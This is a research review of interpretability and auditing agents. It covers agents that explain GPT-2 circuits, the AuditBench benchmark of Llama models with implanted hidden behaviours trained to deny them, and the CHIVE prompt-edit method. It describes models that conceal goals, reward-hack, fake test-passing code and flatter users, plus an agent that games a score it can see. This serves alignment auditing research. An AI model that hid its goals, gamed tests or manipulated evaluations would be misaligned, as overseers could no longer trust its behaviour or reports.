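Haklay and colleagues show part of a run on head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small, one of the name movers. The agent began with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. At the final "to", the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 on the recipient in two other prompts. Its output usually gave the name it attended to a probability above 0.9.

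The agent proposed five explanations. The head might find the recipient of a gift, find anyone who isn't acting, pick the first-named person if that person isn't the subject, look for names at certain positions, or combine the meaning of giving with the grammar of "to". The original prompts couldn't easily separate these because they all describe one person giving something to another. The agent therefore wrote new ones. These are examples from its work on IOI:

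| What the agent wanted to know | A prompt it wrote |
|---|---|
| Does the head need a verb of giving? | "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" |
| What happens when both people act? | "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to" |
| Does the head respond to things other than people? | "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" |

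If the head still attends to "Michael" after "talked to", its attention does not depend on giving. If it does not attend to "the client", the rule may be specific to people.

Some experiments didn't test what the agent intended. To check whether the order of the names mattered, it wrote two prompts, but the recipient came first in both. Its three prompts with other verbs all put the recipient second, so they tested the first-name hypothesis better. The agent requested attention from position 10 for those three prompts. If each word and full stop is one token, one prompt has eleven tokens and the others have ten, so position 10 can't be the last token in all three. The token lookup would have shown this.

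The agent concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, but doesn't do this for companies or other non-human entities. Removing the head's normal contribution lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16, which is evidence that the head plays a causal role.

The agent also concluded that the head carries positional information rather than the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer particular names. This seems to conflict with the agent's logit-lens results, since a head whose output strongly favours one name must be writing something specific to that name. The other name movers still promoted the original name during the patch, which may be why the model did not predict the new one. The documentation may also have contributed to the agent's conclusion, because it has the agent decide whether a patched activation holds semantic or positional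 information, even though a head's output can depend on both.

### Six published circuits

To measure how often the agent was right, Haklay and colleagues compared its explanations with those in published analyses of six circuits.

| Task | What the model must do | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
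| Greater-than | complete an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | supply the last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | give the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

After the agent had described every component, Claude sorted the descriptions into clusters without running further experiments. Three metrics compare the results with the published groups:

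- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose descriptions a judge model, GPT-5, matches to the right published group.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* uses the description of each cluster instead. If the judge matches a cluster of two heads to the name movers but only one of them is a name mover, that cluster scores 0.5.
- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's clusters with the published groups in the way that gives the most agreement, then counts the share of components in the right place.

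As a formula, cluster functionality accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of clusters that the agent produced, $n_j$ is the number of components in cluster $j$, and $r_j$ is the number of those that belong to the published group the judge chose for the cluster. Each cluster has equal weight, whatever its size.

A high score doesn't always require much understanding. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all four MLPs and the other all eight heads, so sorting the components by type would give a perfect assignment score.

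The baseline was a *one-shot* system that also used Claude Opus 4.1. A program applied the interpretability tools to ten of the 20 prompts and patched in activations from ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts. Claude received all the outputs at once and wrote its description from them, and it could not request more.

Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each circuit and clustered each set of descriptions five times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Both systems came reasonably close to the published explanations, but the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-shot system.

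### Fixed and chosen experiments

The comparison tests whether the agent benefited from choosing its own experiments, and on these scores it did not. Because both systems received tool outputs, the comparison cannot show whether the tools themselves help.

Haklay and colleagues had already chosen standard methods for this kind of circuit, restricted the question to components that matter, and specified the token position to study. The one-shot system's fixed batch of results was therefore often enough to pick one description from a published set of two to seven. Letting the agent choose experiments could matter more if it also had to find the components or the relevant positions. The study also tested only one model, and a stronger one might make better use of the ability to choose.

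Most of what the agent did with its extra calls does not count directly towards its scores. Finding that a name mover ignores companies shows a researcher how far an explanation generalises, but the published description covers only the IOI task. The same head can also have different roles in different circuits. Head 9 of layer 9 is a name mover in the IOI circuit and a "letter mover" in the acronym circuit. An explanation that covers both roles would be more complete but might be harder for the judge to match to either published description.

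Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine hypotheses a key advantage. They did not measure whether the agent's explanations predict a component's behaviour on new prompts better than the one-shot explanations do. That comparison would show whether this ability leads to better explanations.

Other systems provide some evidence that experiments help. Khan and colleagues removed the stage where their agent, HYVE, tests its hypotheses by intervention. The share of tasks it described correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only three points with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen3-Coder. This comparison differs from the one in the other study because HYVE lost its experimental tests, while the one-shot system still had patching results. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report gains from revising explanations of SAE features,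 mostly in the first one or two rounds, though their ranking method favoured the revised explanations.

Khan and colleagues also found that a correct answer is weak evidence of a sound investigation. They gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's prescribed stages. It described about 77% of the tasks correctly, the same as HYVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the target model in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the target model.

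The logit lens was more misleading in a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on ten components from a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some look important under the logit lens but have little causal effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct but only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had done best on the small transformers. Gemini often treated a logit-lens or positional pattern as a cause, even though HYVE's procedure included interventions.

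### Disagreements with the published explanations

If an agent disagrees with a published explanation, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete. One such case comes from the Pythia-160M circuit that Tigges, Hanna and colleagues analysed in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They found the circuit with an automatic method, then looked for kinds of head already known from other models and checked them with causal tests. They described head 6 of layer 2 as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one.

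The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text dataset, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still be correct, because 42% is high for one position among many and the examples were not IOI prompts. But a description that leaves out this inconsistent pattern would still count as an error.

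The problem is larger in the entity-tracking circuit, where 40 heads were originally labelled "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the requested box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. By our count, only 12 attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples. Head 5 of layer 15 did so in 90% of examples, head 5 of layer 24 in 17%, and head 13 of layer 14 in 2%. The logit lens showed that the output of head 5 of layer 24 most favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of examples. Some of these heads may do something useful in the circuit, but a single label for all 40 hides large differences between them.

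### Recall of published findings

The training data of the agent's model may also have included the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without tools or web access. By our count, it placed 16 of the 18 heads in their correct groups and left out the two negative name movers. It also wrongly listed two heads as duplicate-token heads, the group that detects the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too.

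It would have been easy to miss that Claude could largely recite the circuit. Claude didn't mention recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. Both systems also made mistakes on the circuit. However, one explanation from the one-shot system used the phrase "name mover", which hints at recall.

Claude could sometimes guess an answer that it didn't remember. It said it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but from one example prompt it proposed that the model links each object to its box, stores the link, processes the question and retrieves the object. This roughly matches the published account, although Claude suggested layers 8 to 11 for the retrieval step and the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. An agent could therefore propose plausible roles from the wording of a task before running any experiment.

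Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on evidence by adding noise to the tool outputs for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the result is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is fully shuffled. The shuffling reassigns probabilities among tokens for the logit lens. It reassigns attention weights for attention patterns and changes in probability for patching.

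Both systems' accuracy barely fell until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then dropped sharply, which would not happen if they were only reciting the published answer. Claude may have filled in missing information from memory at lower noise levels, but the noisy results also retained useful information. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 without noise. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the probability of "Mary" falls to about 0.27, and a random token receives about 0.63. If the random token changes between prompts, an agent can still notice that a name from the prompt keeps appearing near the top.

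The test shows that the systems used the tool outputs, but not that they could have explained the circuit without reading about it beforehand. Claude could have combined its memory with the evidence, and misleading evidence would still have lowered its accuracy. The agent's instructions also told it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving IOI out of their benchmark of small transformers. Their answer key is more reliable, but the circuits are simpler than many in naturally trained models.

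### Scoring clusters by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no human explanations. If two heads perform the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Heads within a good cluster should therefore be more interchangeable than heads from different clusters.

An attention head has two sets of weights that the test swaps separately. The *KQ circuit*, made up of the key and query matrices, determines where the head attends. The *OV circuit*, made up of the value and output matrices, determines what it writes to the residual stream. For each swap, Haklay and colleagues compare the probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

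$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two probability distributions, and the result is zero if they are identical. The distance between two heads is the average of the square roots for the two swaps:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

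If swapping the KQ circuits gave a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV circuits gave 0.16, the distance would be (√0.04 + √0.16)/2 = 0.3. Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 task examples. A 64-head circuit has 2,016 pairs, and each pair needs two swaps, so the model must process about 160,000 altered examples.

The *silhouette score* turns these distances into a measure of cluster quality. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The score is

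$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.25$ scores 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another cluster than to its own. The table shows averages over all heads, with the best run in brackets.

| Circuit | Random clusters | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.739 |
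| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.318 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.378 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The τ between silhouette scores and component assignment accuracy is positive for four circuits and close to zero for Pythia-160M. Clusters with more interchangeable heads therefore usually agree better with the published groups.

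The agent had no consistent advantage on this measure either. On average, it did better than the one-shot system for the two IOI circuits and slightly worse for the other three. All the systems beat random clustering, but even the published groups scored only 0.02 to 0.21 out of a maximum of 1. Either the heads within each published group are not very interchangeable, or swapping weights is a poor way to detect a shared function.

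Swapping two heads' weights may not reliably show whether they do the same job. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, so two heads could do the same job and still fail when they exchange weights. If neither head has much effect on the output, exchanging them will change little, even if they do unrelated things. *No Free Swap* (2026), which exchanges whole layers, similarly finds that layers with similar representations cannot always replace each other.

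The silhouette score also evaluates only the grouping. A cluster of three name movers would receive the same score even if the agent described them as detecting punctuation. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs.

The swap test is a compare-and-intervene operation because it changes two heads and compares the model's outputs before and after. Haklay and colleagues use it only for evaluation, but a developer could package it as a fifth tool that takes two heads and returns their distance. The current clustering step relies on written descriptions, but with this tool the agent could test whether heads belong together. But the silhouette score would no longer be an independent check, because the agent could choose clusters to improve it, much as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent reworded its explanations to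 raise a score it could see.

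## AuditBench: one agent, thirteen sets of tools

The agents described so far received one part of a network, such as an SAE feature or an attention head, and had to explain it. In an *alignment audit*, the investigator receives a whole model and has to find out whether it has hidden or unintended behaviours, so deciding where to look is much of the work. To compare tools in an audit, researchers can implant a behaviour in a model, give the same agent different sets of tools, and count how often it finds the behaviour with each set.

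### The 2025 investigator agent

In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described an agent that could chat with a target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. They tested the agent on a model built for an earlier exercise with human researchers, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes. The model's hidden goal is to give whatever answers *reward models* rate highly. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. The target model had learned from invented documents that reward models make certain errors, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Its developers trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and not to admit its goal. They left five other errors out of this training to test whether it would exploit those too.

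The agent uncovered the goal in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts could explain a gain of this size, since four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. But the outer loop still had to pick out the correct finding from the wrong ones.

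Bricken and colleagues also repeated the test with different sets of tools. The agent benefited most from the interpretability tools and from *semantic search*, which finds training examples by meaning. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) suggests this may be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability is becoming useful for alignment.

He also describes weaknesses in the test. Some training documents more or less state what is wrong with the model, so an agent that finds one has most of the answer. The developers had only this one model and used it both to improve the agent and to measure its success.

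Marks proposes judging auditing tools by how much they raise an agent's success rate across a standard set of test models. Such a set took a lot of labor to build. He estimates that the hidden-goal model alone took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work.

### Fifty-six models with known behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger and simpler set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. A third responds to impossible programming problems with code that just returns the answers needed to pass the tests.

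Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- *Transcript distillation* trains the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses 40,000 invented documents about researchers who observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. During the audit, a system prompt tells the target that it is PRISM-4.

At this stage, many models admitted the behaviour when asked. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 51% for the document-trained models and 9% for the transcript-trained ones. So they added a second round of training against confession, in two versions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations with the confessions removed. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made the models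 more secretive. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

The agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always send messages, set a system prompt and continue a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one other set of tools. A run continues until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs. The agent then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model decides whether any of them is correct.

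Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool set, for a total of 11,648 runs by our calculation. With ten guesses, an agent could sometimes be right without any evidence by listing common faults such as flattery and self-promotion. This affects the success rates more than the differences between tool sets, since the number of guesses is the same for every tool set.

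### From operations to reports

The 12 additional tool sets are black-box, scaffolded or white-box. Scaffolded tools are black-box tools that use a second model to write many inputs for the target.

| Tool set | The agent supplies | The tool returns | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | a message and the first words of the reply | a reply that begins with those words | black-box |
| User sampling | optional instructions, or an existing conversation | a message that the target writes as if it were the user | black-box |
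| Text completion | any text | the target's continuation, without the usual chat format | black-box |
| Petri | nothing, or the number of a transcript | summaries of 50 earlier test conversations, or one of them in full | black-box |
| Scaffolded versions of the first three | an optional hint and a batch size of 20 or 100 | every generated input with the target's output | scaffolded |
| Steering (two versions) | a message | a normal reply and a steered reply | white-box |
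| SAE | nothing | labels of features active on 50 fixed prompts | white-box |
| Logit lens | nothing | intermediate token predictions on the same prompts | white-box |
| Activation oracle | nothing | descriptions in words of activations on the same prompts | white-box |

Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri, itself an auditing agent, on each target beforehand. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

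The agent supplies no arguments for the last three tools, so it cannot choose the text, layer or token position and only reads a finished report. The 50 prompts are about secrets and hidden goals in general terms. One is about what the target would reveal in debug mode, and another is about what secret advice it would give a successor. None of these tools lets the agent examine the target's activations while the target discusses Russia or writes code. The activation oracle could in principle answer different questions, but this tool always sends it the same one, five times for each token.

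Raw outputs would be far too long for the agent to read. If each prompt had 40 tokens, listing the 50 strongest SAE features at every token would produce 100,000 labels. Sheshadri and colleagues shorten the SAE report in three steps:

1. The program records activations at layer 50 and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes features that represent only syntax or other low-level patterns.
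3. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores how well the features at each token fit a common theme, from 0 to 1. The tool discards tokens with scores below 0.4.

The last step assumes that useful evidence comes in groups. If one unusual feature appeared among 49 unrelated ones, the filter would probably discard the token. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, so it may have no feature for something a target learned during additional training.

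The logit-lens filter compares the token predictions at layer 50 with the final ones and keeps only tokens where the two differ greatly, with a KL divergence above 12. This could reveal words that the target represents internally but does not output. However, the filter will also keep tokens where the logit lens itself is unreliable.

Steering is the only white-box tool that lets the agent choose its own prompt, but the agent cannot choose the direction or the strength. One version uses an "honesty" direction and the other a direction derived from prefilled confessions. The honesty direction comes from one pair of conversations. In both, a system prompt tells the model to act as a parenting adviser who plays down children's problems, and a user asks whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The assistant admits this in one and denies it in the other. The difference between their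 activations may represent honesty, but it may also represent a general tendency to confess when accused.

### Results

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond were easy to find because they appeared in ordinary replies.

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion made almost no difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. Their scaffolded versions, in which a second model writes the inputs, reached 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%, the three highest rates in the study. The second model is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain did not come from a more capable model.

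Some of the gain may come from the study's limit of 25,000 tokens per run, which doesn't count text written by a scaffolded tool's second model. An agent that writes 100 prompts itself, at 80 tokens each, uses almost a third of that limit, while an agent that requests 100 prompts from a scaffolded tool uses only a few dozen tokens. A fairer test would give both agents the same total token limit, or have a program call the ordinary tool 100 times with random inputs. This would separate the benefit of more samples from the benefit of better inputs.

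The results also depend heavily on how the targets were trained:

| Target's training | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Success with scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, then SFT | less than 1 point apart | about 31% on average for both groups of transcript-trained models |
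| Transcripts, then KTO | 3.8 points lower | as above |

The 31% is our calculation from the overall rate of 58.0%. Scaffolded text completion works best on document-trained models, probably because it has them continue a document, as they did in training. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A researcher who tested only document-trained models would have greatly overestimated these tools.

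The averages for white-box tools combine five very different results. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering did best, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group. Honesty steering lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, 13.2 points below chat alone.

Honesty steering may also explain most of the apparent harm from white-box tools on KTO-trained models. If it lowered success by 13.2 points there too, the other four tools would average 1 to 1.5 points below chat alone. On document-trained models with SFT, where honesty steering lowered success by 11 points, the other four would average about 51%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. These averages for the four tools are our estimates, but they suggest that a developer should choose white-box tools individually rather than as a group.

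### The tool-to-agent gap

To develop the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues needed tests that used fewer resources than full investigations. In these *static evaluations*, a program runs the tool on a target in a fixed way and a language model examines the output. One version asks Claude Haiku 4.5 to make ten guesses from the output alone. The other gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct answer and asks whether each output is strong evidence for it.

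Some tools did well in static evaluations but did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer three explanations.

#### Agents underuse the tool

In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it, so those runs differed from runs with chat alone only in the longer list of tools. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals some behaviours of the document-trained models, but with the ordinary version, the agent found these behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

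When agents did use a tool, they often used it badly. Prefilling works by starting the target on a reply it would normally avoid, but many agents supplied opening words the target would probably have chosen anyway. In an earlier version of the experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often called even a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat.

The static evaluation avoids this problem because a program makes the calls. For text completion, the program prompts the target 50 times with the single word "Dear" and collects the continuations. No agent has to think of using the tool or decide when it has enough samples.

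#### Noisy outputs distract agents

Agents that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many test messages to the target as agents with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, the agent used its messages to test ideas from them, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Agents with chat alone almost never considered self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios focus on opportunities for sabotage, but most of the implanted behaviours are unrelated to it.

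Petri was still useful for some behaviours. With its summaries, agents found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Overall, success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Agents were free to use Petri for new ideas while continuing their own tests, and those that did so might have found both behaviours.

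Honesty steering caused a similar problem. Steered targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. The conversations used to compute the steering direction may have contributed, since they differ in whether the assistant confesses to a hidden agenda. The procedure for choosing the steering strength measured the share of outputs that pointed to the true behaviour, so it penalised a false confession no more than an uninformative reply. A false confession is much worse for an agent, which may spend the rest of the run investigating it.

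#### Agents fail to form the right hypothesis

On the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was relevant evidence, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the target an impossible problem and checking whether its code copied the expected answers.

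Agents can misread black-box evidence in the same way. Petri's summaries described one target as increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, which was the implanted behaviour, but agents interpreted this as sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

Part of the gap arises because the judge in one of the static evaluations already knows the target's behaviour. If it knows that the target fakes programming solutions, it will easily see why a feature about programming problems is relevant. The agent isn't told the behaviour, so it has to pick that feature out of a long list and work out what it means. The other static evaluation is a fairer comparison because Haiku also has to guess the behaviour.

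The static and agent versions of a tool also differ in their inputs. The static evaluation of the SAE uses one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent receives results from 50 prompts. The report the agent receives is longer and covers different text, which may explain some of the difference in success.

### When SAE features helped

SAE features were much more useful for one of the models that are sceptical of AI regulation. This model learned the behaviour from documents and was trained with SFT not to confess it. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool. The report contained features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found that the target opposed regulation of AI in particular.

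The difference from the programming case may come from how much the agent had to work out beyond the evidence. Once it knew the topic was AI regulation, almost any question about specific laws could reveal the bias. Knowing the topic was programming was not enough, because the target behaves normally on problems that have a solution.

This success is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears. Sheshadri and colleagues had used the same model, along with 11 others, to choose the SAE filter's threshold. Other tools also worked better on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling and with scaffolded text completion. Chance may also have contributed. By our calculation, if the SAE tool had no effect, an advantage at least this large would occur in just under 1% of comparisons, and there were 56 comparisons for SAEs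 alone. But the relevant features in the report make a real effect more likely.

Scaffolded user sampling succeeded more clearly on the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. When the target had to write messages as a user, it often introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, probably because its training data contained such users. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT. Sheshadri and colleagues had not used this behaviour to develop their tools.

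These large differences fit a prediction Fabien Roger made in a comment on Marks's post. He expected an auditing method to succeed almost always on some models and almost never on others. If so, an auditor should look for tools that together cover different kinds of behaviour. AuditBench's main comparison adds one tool set at a time, so it cannot show which combination would work best.

### How far the ranking applies

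The researchers implanted each behaviour with a small amount of specialised training. Such *narrow fine-tuning* can leave clear traces in a model's activations, which may make these targets easier to audit than a model whose faults developed gradually during ordinary training. But success rates were still low on transcript-trained models with KTO, so not every target is easy to audit.

Accidental side effects of training can also distort the results. In the first version of the benchmark, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, KTO-trained targets sometimes finished a reply and then generated the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the agents' transcripts. Because the generated messages resemble the output of the user-sampling tool, the bug may have given agents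 some of that tool's benefit even when they could only chat with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, and the results given here come from the corrected version.

Almost all the evidence also comes from one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B but did not use them for the main comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the Qwen models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than ordinary Qwen did. An agent that fails to find a behaviour in one of the Qwen models may therefore fail because the model barely shows it. The same concern does not apply to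 the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in the AuditBench tests.

Tool development and testing also overlap. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which cover six of the 14 behaviours. All 12 had SFT, so tuning may explain some of the advantage that white-box tools showed on SFT models. This setup improves on the 2025 study, but separate results for the other eight behaviours would better show how the tools perform on new ones.

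The choice of investigator may matter most for the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger model might call text completion without prompting, recognise a false confession or think of giving the target an impossible programming problem. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Their main results do not test this, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator throughout.

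Results also depend on what is hidden in the model, which may explain why interpretability tools did so much better in 2025. Anthropic's open replication of the hidden-goal model used Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as AuditBench. Simple black-box methods failed to reveal the goal, while an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning gave a useful clue. That goal is an abstract reason behind many separate habits, so seeing a few of them does not reveal it. Many AuditBench behaviours are themselves visible habits, which an agent can discover by collecting enough varied replies.

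### Later tools on the same benchmark

Scaffolded black-box tools led only until April 2026, when Shenoy, Yang and colleagues published *Introspection Adapters*, which introduced a way to train a model to report what it has learned. They fine-tuned many copies of a base model, each with a different behaviour, and then trained one small set of additional weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. A researcher can add those weights to a new target built on the same base model and ask the target what it learned.

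*Introspection Adapters* reports that AuditBench's agent did substantially better with an introspection adapter than with any earlier tool, including scaffolded prefilling and activation oracles. The adapter is a white-box tool because it changes the target's weights. AuditBench's original ranking therefore applies to the tools it tested and doesn't show that black-box access is generally better for agents. The adapter's output may have helped because it describes a possible behaviour in plain words, while a list of SAE features leaves the agent to work out the behaviour.

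How well other new methods work still depends on how the target was trained. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests SVD rank truncation, which relies on the finding that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few directions. The technique did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed close to the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

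## CHIVE: whether reading activations helps predict behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three white-box tools on behaviours that nobody implanted, such as a model misreading a line of code, whereas AuditBench uses behaviours that researchers trained into the target model. The paper's system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd responses to ordinary prompts and edits the prompts to find out what causes them. With any of the three tools, agents that could read the target's activations predicted the effects of the edits no better than an agent that could only read the conversation.

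Nobody knows the true cause of most model behaviour, so researchers usually can't check an explanation against a correct answer. But a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes, a property researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*. Anyone with access to the model can check such a prediction by running it on the changed input.

### The four steps

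1. *Sample.* The program runs the target model on thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. *Investigate.* An investigator agent, also Opus 4.6, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. After each edit the program collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for each one. This gives the rate of the behaviour before and after the edit. For the tool test, the agent ran about 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour.
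4. *Verify.* A separate judge model checks whether the experiments isolate the claimed cause and scores the support from 1 to 10. For the tool test, the researchers kept investigations with a score of at least 8.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the arguments 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent's experiments included these:

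| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| none | 87% |
| rename both parameters to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| rename only `max` | 17% |
| rename only `min` | 7% |
| rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |

The error depends mainly on two names that together suggest a range, and the rest of the script has little to do with it.

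A prompt edit is an intervention on the input. It measures the total effect of one part of the prompt, across all paths through the network, and needs no access to activations. Unlike activation patching, it can't show which components carry the effect. It is also hard to use when the suspected cause isn't a piece of text, such as a model's unstated belief that it is being tested.

### From experiments to test questions

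The agent's explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used the measured rates as the correct answers instead. Each investigation supplied up to four claims. Each claim was that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15.

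The gap between the two thresholds protects against sampling noise. With 30 responses per prompt and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

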